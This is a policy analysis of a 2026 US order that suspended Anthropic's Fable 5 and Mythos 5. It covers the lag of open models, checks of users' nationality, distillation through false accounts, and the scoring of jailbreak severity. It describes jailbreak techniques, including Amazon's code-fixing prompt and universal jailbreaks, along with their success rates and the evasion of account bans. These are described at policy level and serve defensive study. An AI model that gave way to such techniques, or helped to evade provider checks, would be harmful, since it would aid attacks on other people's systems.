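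| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's launch to the release of Kimi's weights |

The gap on private benchmarks is probably larger because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed since then. Its December results suggest the gap has stayed about the same since July.

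The gap also varies with the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

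The argument from substitutes is strong against the restriction on Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had used the model mainly to find flaws, which other models could already do. The argument is much weaker against restricting Mythos 5, because no open model matched it in June. AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, as the first open model to match it.

### Why US review leaves out open models

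Officials have not published their reasons for limiting the White House's review to closed models, but the review's design suggests one. Early access for trusted partners and safeguards that improve after launch are most useful if the developer keeps control of the model, and it loses that control when it publishes the weights.

The other likely reason is that Chinese developers of open models would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Z.ai did voluntarily limit GLM-5.3 to selected security partners at first, but the model's weights were public by September.

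Neither reason means that open models are safer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but it can test such a model only after the developer shares or publishes it. An American developer planning to publish its weights could still submit them for review first, and that would be the last chance to act on the testers' findings.

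### What a head start is worth

Supporters of restrictions can accept that open models will catch up and still defend a delay. AISI calls the gap between open and closed models "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April gave defenders such a window before the arrival of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities.

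To illustrate the value of a window, suppose a new model can find 100 flaws of a certain kind, defenders fix them at a steady rate, and open models catch up after six months. One flaw that attackers can find for one month counts as one flaw-month of exposure.

| Time to fix all 100 flaws | Everyone gets the model at once | Only defenders get it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100 × 4 ÷ 2 = 200 flaw-months | 0 |
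| 10 months | 100 × 10 ÷ 2 = 500 flaw-months | 40 × 4 ÷ 2 = 80 flaw-months |

With a six-month head start, defenders who need four months to fix the flaws finish two months before attackers catch up. If they need ten months, 40 flaws are still open when attackers catch up, but the head start still removes 84% of the exposure.

A suspension that also shuts out defenders increases exposure to unfixed flaws, because open models keep improving in the meantime. If defenders in the ten-month case lost the model for 19 days and could fix nothing without it, about 46 flaws would remain after six months instead of 40, and exposure would rise from 80 flaw-months to about 107. The open letter's complaint is therefore strongest against orders like the one in June, and does not apply to programmes such as Project Glasswing that give defenders early access.

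The example favors restrictions in two ways. It assumes that attackers have no useful model for six months, and it treats all flaws alike, although an attacker may need only one of the 40 that remain. However, restricting access may also slow the development of open models, since rivals have fewer chances to train on a restricted model's answers.

### How fast defenders fix flaws

Repair times vary too much to sum up in one number. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, and each one stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

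Browsers are among the quickest products to update, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that even this can be too slow. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix before the update reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes and up to 48 hours to find the flaws they repaired and attack the current release. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

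The results have limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the test environment. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. Still, once open models are this capable, attackers may be able to turn a published fix into a working attack several days before a weekly update reaches users.

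Hospitals and other organisations that cannot update quickly are worse off. Papadatos, a critic cited by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The ten-month case is probably more accurate than the four-month case for these slower organisations, so a head start is valuable but does not fully protect them.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that the head start had mattered so much. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and wondered whether "fine" was the right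 word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

His original comparison is weaker than it looks because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. The calm in September therefore cannot show what a leak in April would have done. Still, the worst predictions have not come true. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

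### What supporters of open access concede

Most of these critics accept some rules. R Street asks for "durable and predictable" frameworks, and the open letter sets terms for regulation, although not every signatory thinks regulation is the right approach. The signatories agree that Mythos-class models are good at turning flaws into attacks, and they treat repairing a safeguard after a jailbreak as ordinary security work.

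A presumption of open access also lets providers act against identified attackers. If a provider catches a customer breaking into other people's systems, it can close the account without taking access away from defenders. It can do the same to a group like the Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic detected in 2025. Closing an account this way requires evidence about a particular user, and the critics said an order against every foreigner lacked such evidence.

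The presumption against restricting access is hardest to defend for open weights. Officials can wait for evidence that a hosted model causes harm and then have the provider cut off access, but that evidence would come too late once a model's weights are published. Anyone who wants proof of harm before a restriction therefore has good reason to ask for more testing before a developer publishes weights than before it opens a hosted service. US review currently involves more testing for hosted services than for open weights.

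## Whether providers can tell permitted users from barred ones

A ban on a class of people is harder to apply than a ban on one customer, because the provider has to work out which customers belong to the class. The order of 12 June required Anthropic to do this by nationality, immediately and under threat of criminal penalties.

### What Anthropic knew about its users in June

Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, people provide a name, an email address and a phone number when they sign up, and payment details if they buy anything. Anthropic also derives an approximate location from the user's internet address, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. These details are a fair guide to where someone lives but a poor guide to citizenship. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco probably has an American phone number and bank card, while an American teacher in Seoul may have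 neither.

Anthropic knows less about the people behind a business account, because the customer controls their data. Many of these people never log in to Claude. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which send requests through the API. If a contractor in Brazil uses such a tool, the provider may see only the company's API key. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a customer could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

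Amazon, which resells models through Bedrock, would also have had to separate permitted users from barred ones, and cloud companies probably had little reason to record nationality for export purposes. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2011 Commerce Department opinion that found a cloud provider did not need licences for its own foreign IT staff, even if they could see customers' controlled data.

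Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. That explanation is convincing for the evening of 12 June but less complete for the two weeks that followed. The company had announced identity checks for some users in April, and could in principle have reopened Fable 5 to individuals who showed an American passport. Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic would have had to check millions of passports for a restriction it hoped would end soon, and still could not have served most businesses that employ foreigners.

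### What each check can establish

Providers have six main kinds of check, and only one of them produces direct evidence of citizenship.

| Check | What it establishes | How it fails | Cost in privacy and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where a connection comes from | Users can connect through another country | Little new data; shuts out permitted users who are travelling |
| Payment | That somebody can pay, and often where the card comes from | Foreign residents have local cards; employers pay for staff; criminals steal cards | Little new data; shuts out people without a suitable card |
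| Identity documents | Who opened the account and, with a passport, one citizenship | Someone else may use the account | Sensitive documents and facial data; shuts out people without accepted papers |
| Verification of organisations | That an organisation exists and a named person represents it | Its staff, contractors and owners may remain unknown | Little personal data; shuts out independent researchers and informal groups |
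| Ownership | Who controls a company | Owners can hide behind other companies | Mostly business records; shuts out all of a company's staff, whatever their work |
| Monitoring of use | What an account does, and whether it acts together with others | It works only after use has begun, and light use attracts little attention | The provider analyses users' traffic; innocent users may face an identity check or a ban |

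A document check designed to deter abuse may not work as a nationality check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a driving licence as acceptable ID, but American states also issue licences to foreign residents. A passport is better evidence of nationality, but it can also mislead. If Rozenshtein is right that the export rules exempt permanent residents, an Indian citizen with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5 in June, but a check based only on passports would have rejected that person.

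The check also identifies only the person who took it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys from a company's software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even careful verification of the key's owner would not have told the provider anything about the thieves.

Document checks intrude on privacy the most. Persona, an outside firm, holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, which can look at them when, for example, it reviews an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that the policy in force since 8 July also covers templates of users' facial geometry. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs or temporary paper documents, so some permitted users cannot prove they are eligible.

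Providers could check users less intrusively through an outside firm. For its age check, Anthropic uses a company called Yoti, which deletes the user's documents after the check and returns only a pass or a fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. A similar service could report whether someone is a US citizen or permanent resident without giving the provider their passport. But a provider under investigation could not produce the document later to show why it had admitted someone, so the government would have to accept the firm's result as proof.

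### What a one per cent error rate means

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and a rule bars 60% of them. A check that is wrong 1% of the time would:

- admit 60,000,000 × 0.01 = 600,000 barred users;
- reject 40,000,000 × 0.01 = 400,000 permitted users.

If the provider makes the check stricter, it also rejects more of the people it is allowed to serve. The second row below illustrates this with invented error rates.

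| Policy | Barred users admitted | Permitted users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1% of the time in both directions | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Stricter: admits 0.1% of barred users, rejects 5% of permitted ones | 60,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Switch the model off for everyone | 0 | 40,000,000 |

Anthropic chose the last row, a complete shutdown. The reported text of the order set no acceptable error rate, so each foreigner Anthropic admitted by mistake might have counted as a violation. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, attributed the shutdown to the possible consequences of non-compliance. Reddie asks how much diligence the government should expect from providers and how much imperfection it should accept. Without answers, a cautious provider will prefer to reject too many people.

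The calculation also overstates how well the check works, because it treats errors as random. A foreign student who fills in a form honestly is easy to identify, but an intelligence service will keep trying until it gets through. The 600,000 barred users who get through would probably include a large share of those the government most wants to stop.

Under a narrower ban, permitted users make up a larger share of the people the check rejects. If only 1 million of the 100 million accounts belong to barred users, the same check admits 10,000 of them and rejects the other 990,000. It also rejects 990,000 permitted users, so half of its rejections are mistakes. When few users are barred, it makes more sense to check only accounts that show some warning sign.

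### Bans on countries and their companies

Anthropic already uses identity checks to enforce its own rules. It does not offer its services in some places, including China, Russia and Iran. If an account seems to operate from one of these places, or to resell Claude without permission, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user does not provide it.

A ban based on location alone is easy to apply, but companies can lawfully get around it by opening a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to companies controlled by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such firms. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports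 that an executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

Other developers set different access rules. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they were supplying the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has blacklisted all three parent companies, but the sales were legal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI said it had suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba.

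The Commerce Department has also tried an ownership test. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that the department extended its licence requirements to foreign companies at least 50% owned, in total, by firms on certain restricted lists, and then suspended the rule. A joint venture exactly half owned by a Chinese company could fall under the Commerce rule if that company was on a list, but it would not meet Anthropic's test of more than 50% ownership. Anthropic could still bar the venture if it judged that the Chinese partner had control.

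An ownership test fits the risk better than a nationality test, since it does not bar a Chinese student for having a Chinese passport. But it works only if the provider knows who owns the customer. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer MiniMax had set up a shell company, with no obvious links to MiniMax, that offered access to American models, apparently so that MiniMax could collect the models' answers for training.

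### False accounts in practice

The best evidence on how bans work comes from attempts to copy Claude through distillation, which takes so many questions that it leaves traces. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wrote to US senators about Alibaba in June. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories.

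| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba, in the June letter | April to June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba, in the September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
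| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so either the traffic grew sharply in the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories and advocates stricter export controls. The numbers also exclude any campaign Anthropic failed to detect.

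Even so, they show the limits of checking accounts one at a time. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through the 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which looks like ordinary use. Alibaba's accounts were busier, with up to about 850 exchanges each on the peak day. Anthropic found such networks by looking for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts.

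Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic judged that one of them was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was using the model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. This is close to the kind of user that worried Lutnick, but the user did not know that Claude was answering, so an honest declaration of nationality would not have reached Anthropic. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which required no account.

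Bans still have some effect. Alibaba had to move its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first. But Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Monitoring is more useful against large operations, which have to keep sending millions of requests, than against a single spy who asks ten questions a day.

### Listing who may use a model

Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed the organisations that could regain access. Everyone else remained barred by default, so Anthropic did not have to search all its accounts for foreigners. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was already working to restore access for the listed organisations.

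The list also requires an impostor to get into a particular organisation's account, which that organisation has its own reasons to protect. Under a ban on a class of people, an impostor only has to look like one of millions of permitted users. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved users could reach. That is encouraging, though Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices.

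Lists also have weaknesses. The quoted part of the letter mentions "foreign national employees", which leaves it unclear whether a listed bank's foreign contractors could use Mythos 5. Anthropic would also have to rely on the bank to remove people who leave. And a provider may identify an organisation correctly but still be wrong to approve it, as the dispute over the South Korean telecoms company showed.

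The biggest drawback of a list of approved organisations is that it excludes many permitted users. In the example above, a list of 100 organisations with 10,000 users each would admit 1 million people and leave out the other 39 million whom the rule permits. This may be acceptable for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public, but for Fable 5 it would have amounted to withdrawing the product. For a mass-market model, a ban on named companies and the firms they own is more practical, as long as the government accepts that some barred users will get through.

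### Checking customers in advance

Businesses can do some of the work before another order arrives. Greenberg Traurig advises them to find every tool that could call a controlled model, including those that switch to it automatically, and to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use it. Hengesbaugh says an American company should know which of its staff could keep using a model under a nationality rule. He also suggests spreading work across several models, but concedes that this may be costly and inefficient.

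With such records, a business could confirm to Anthropic that only permitted staff use a given account. Anthropic would then depend on thousands of customers to do this honestly, but it would not have to collect their employees' passports. The government would need to decide whether a provider that relied on a false confirmation had broken the law.

Individuals are harder to prepare for. Suppose 40 million permitted users submitted documents after an order, and 2% of cases needed ten minutes of human review each. Those 800,000 cases would take about 133,000 hours, or roughly 17 working days for 1,000 reviewers, compared with the nineteen days the June shutdown lasted. Checking everyone beforehand would avoid the delay, but providers would have to collect identity documents from millions of people for an order that might never come.

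Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which impostors had exploited most often. Reddie favours combining such vetting with technical safeguards, monitoring and government oversight to make misuse harder, though not to eliminate it. This is a reasonable standard for stopping abuse, but it would not satisfy an order barring every foreigner.

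Better nationality checks could also make such orders more common. An order that cut off only foreigners would cause less disruption in the United States, and officials would probably face less pressure to lift it.

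## When a safeguard failure justifies a suspension

Even a perfect nationality check would not have settled whether the fault in Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify an order. Every advanced model would probably fail the simplest test, which is whether a jailbreak exists. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it suspected no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It added that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

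Anthropic had an obvious reason to argue this, but outside testers have found much the same. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems, says it already had eleven jailbreaks when Amazon's made headlines. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards. In November the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have roughly even odds of at least one success after 50 attempts on the first model or 12 on the second:

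1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51 and 1 − 0.943¹² ≈ 0.51

Real attackers might do better, because they learn from failures, or worse, because the provider closes their accounts.

People also disagree about whether a bypass has happened. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

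### What the classifiers should stop

In July Anthropic published the four groups into which Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
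| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the last two groups that the classifiers block. A minor jailbreak gets only these requests past the classifiers. Anthropic usually rates a narrow harmful jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind, since it can help with each step of an attack.

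Universal jailbreaks of advanced models exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that tested four models in July. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the same tests. Both findings about GPT-5.6 Sol can be true, because a safeguard can withstand one set of attacks and fail against another.

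Amazon's jailbreak doesn't fit neatly into any one of Anthropic's groups. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic classed it as minor. Anthropic's list does count finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. But the technique also produced code that exploited one of the flaws, and the list puts exploit development in the high-risk group, with no exception for easy exploits. Judged by the list alone, that result looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak.

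### The four-part score

Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it published with the list, depends less on the type of request than on what an attacker gains. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Zero, if weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it revealed several flaws |
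| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or prompting skill to turn the technique into an attack | Probably high for finding flaws, less clear for a whole attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Arguable: Amazon reported it privately, but had found it within two days |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. This is reasonable, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easily it spreads. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak should therefore be rated CJS-0.

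The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain.

By the same logic, one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity of another's jailbreaks. If Grok 4.5 will give a dangerous answer after a $300 attack, it is unclear whether that answer counts as "widely available" when someone scores a jailbreak of Fable 5. Counting it makes sense when deciding on a suspension, because suspending a model achieves little if attackers can get the same answer elsewhere. But it would also mean treating every developer more leniently because one has weak safeguards.

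Testers can also overestimate the gain. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the paper behind FAR.AI's tests, acknowledges that the tests did not directly assess whether a model's harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Some earlier jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, but the paper cites recent research in which the loss of quality disappears as models improve, so developers cannot rely on that effect.

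Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise the final level but never to lower it. They might raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in common software, or for a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon. This stops a developer from lowering a high score afterwards, though the developer can still choose low scores at the start.

### Who ran the tests

Anthropic itself ran the tests behind the score of zero for capability gain. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

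These tests show that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special, but not what someone else could have obtained with the same technique. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so an attacker who used the technique on harder code might have found flaws that Haiku would miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe any tests on harder code.

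Most outside experts sided with Anthropic, including Katie Moussouris and the signatories of the security professionals' open letter. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, praised both the old safeguards and the new ones, but Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, named CAISI as the source of the analysis behind the order. Both accounts can be true, because strong safeguards can still have a hole. General praise therefore doesn't settle whether this hole justified a shutdown.

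The figure of over 99% for the new classifier also comes from Anthropic and covers only the technique in Amazon's report. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the number of failures matters much less.

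An attack success rate does not show how serious each failure was. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading AI agents by the worst action they take during an attack, from level 0 for refusing or doing only what the user wanted to level 6 for a chain of increasingly harmful steps. In the paper's tests, one defence had no successful attacks by the usual measure but still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope.

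Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms the new classifier causes. Its benefit is also hard to see, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop them, attackers lose little, while programmers whose harmless requests are blocked get a weaker model. The classifier may still be worthwhile if it also stops the technique from working on harder code.

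Any test of a repaired safeguard should also measure how often it blocks harmless requests. Otherwise, a developer could pass by blocking nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures this for models in general. The index combines how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, with how reliably it answers harmless ones.

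### From a company's draft to an industry scale

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum's system rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The idea has therefore spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. However, the Forum conceded in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for cyber risk can be hard to set.

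It is unclear whether any government has adopted either scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says AI still has no common hazard scale like the one for nuclear facilities. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and several other agencies to publish one within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Such a scale would rate whole models, so officials would still need a way to rate individual jailbreaks.

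Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but object to developers grading their own failures, because a company that boasts of strong safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak. Some companies hardly respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

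Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could override the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse, like the one software security has had since 1988, would grade reports and notify the government and every affected developer at once.

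Two further factors matter for a suspension: whether the jailbreak transfers to other models and whether developers can patch it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists both among the things to weigh before publishing details of a jailbreak. If a technique works on every major model, suspending one of them mostly sends attackers to the others. If a developer can patch the fault within a day, a suspension may end before it has done much good. Neither factor has its own score in Anthropic's draft.

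### Who must prove what

A severity score doesn't settle how sure officials must be before they act, and the bills in Congress set different standards of proof. For jailbreaks, dividing the burden of proof makes sense. Officials should first show that the technique works and what it lets users do. The developer, which has the model and the usage records, should then show that users gain little from the technique or that a fix works. Because the developer has an interest in the result, an independent tester should repeat any comparison with weaker models.

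In June neither side fully met this standard. By Anthropic's account, officials offered only verbal evidence, and the company answered with its own tests.

Whether secret evidence is enough depends on what it is about. Officials who suspect that a foreign intelligence service is using a model can give the provider a list of accounts to close without explaining how they identified them. With a jailbreak, the developer needs the actual prompts to reproduce the fault and fix it, so withholding them prolongs the danger that the order is meant to end. It is sensible to keep the prompts from the public until a fix is ready, after which officials could publish a general description and the severity score.

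### Steps before a full suspension

A government can usually start with something less drastic than a shutdown:

1. **A fix by a deadline.** The model stays in service while the developer trains a better classifier. This suits minor jailbreaks and most narrow ones.
2. **A limit on one function.** The developer widens the safety margin or sends all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. In June this would have annoyed programmers but spared people who used Fable 5 for other work.
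3. **Fewer users.** Only vetted organisations keep access, as with Mythos 5 after 26 June. This suits a universal jailbreak, because a limit on one function depends on the same classifiers that the jailbreak defeats.
4. **A full suspension.** This is for a severe jailbreak that attackers are using or could easily obtain, when the developer cannot contain it in any other way.

Officials do not have to take the steps in order. An attack under way on a power grid would justify starting with the last one. On the published evidence, Amazon's jailbreak justified the first step and perhaps a few days of the second. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels at all hours.

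Before launch, a developer can also delay a model's release, which does less harm because nobody depends on the model yet. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

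### Weak evidence and large harm

If officials wait for proof that a safeguard failure is dangerous, that proof may be an attack. Criminals already use jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help design explosives and plan attacks. Ten days after the June order, intelligence bodies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes them as writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months".

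A rough calculation supports acting early when the possible damage is large. Suppose a three-day suspension costs users $150 million, an attack would cost $10 billion, and the suspension would halve the chance of an attack because some attackers have no good substitute. The suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack in those three days is above 3%:

$150 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.5) = 0.03

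Officials could reasonably act on evidence far short of proof. But if the attackers could use other models almost as well, and the suspension lowered the chance of an attack by only 1%, the probability of an attack would have to be 150% to justify the suspension, which is impossible. When the possible harm is very large, officials can be less sure that an attack is coming, but they still need to ask whether the suspension would prevent it.

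Supporters of early action can fairly reply that nobody knows in the first hours how much a jailbreak adds, but a first comparison with other models can be quick. Anthropic had checked the findings in Amazon's report against GPT-5.5 by the time it announced the shutdown on the evening of 12 June. CAISI could probably have repeated that check within days. Testing the technique on harder code would take longer, so weak evidence might support a brief limit on cybersecurity requests during that testing.

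Acting on weak evidence also discourages people from producing better evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers already ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record could help show negligence. If one report can take a product off the market, developers have more reason not to look for jailbreaks, and partners such as Amazon may hesitate before reporting them to the government. If the first step were short and narrow, developers and their partners would have less to lose from an honest report.

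The case for suspending access quickly is stronger when the failed safeguard covers biological or chemical weapons than when it covers software attacks. A software company can often repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Defenders look for software flaws every day, so they also lose less from a temporary block on questions about making such weapons than from a block on finding flaws.

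## Whether governments use the power to suspend predictably

A severity scale is useful only if officials apply it to every developer in the same way, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the company was already in court over an earlier government sanction. Two courts have since ruled on that sanction and disagreed about whether it was retaliation.

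### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed.

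On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes.

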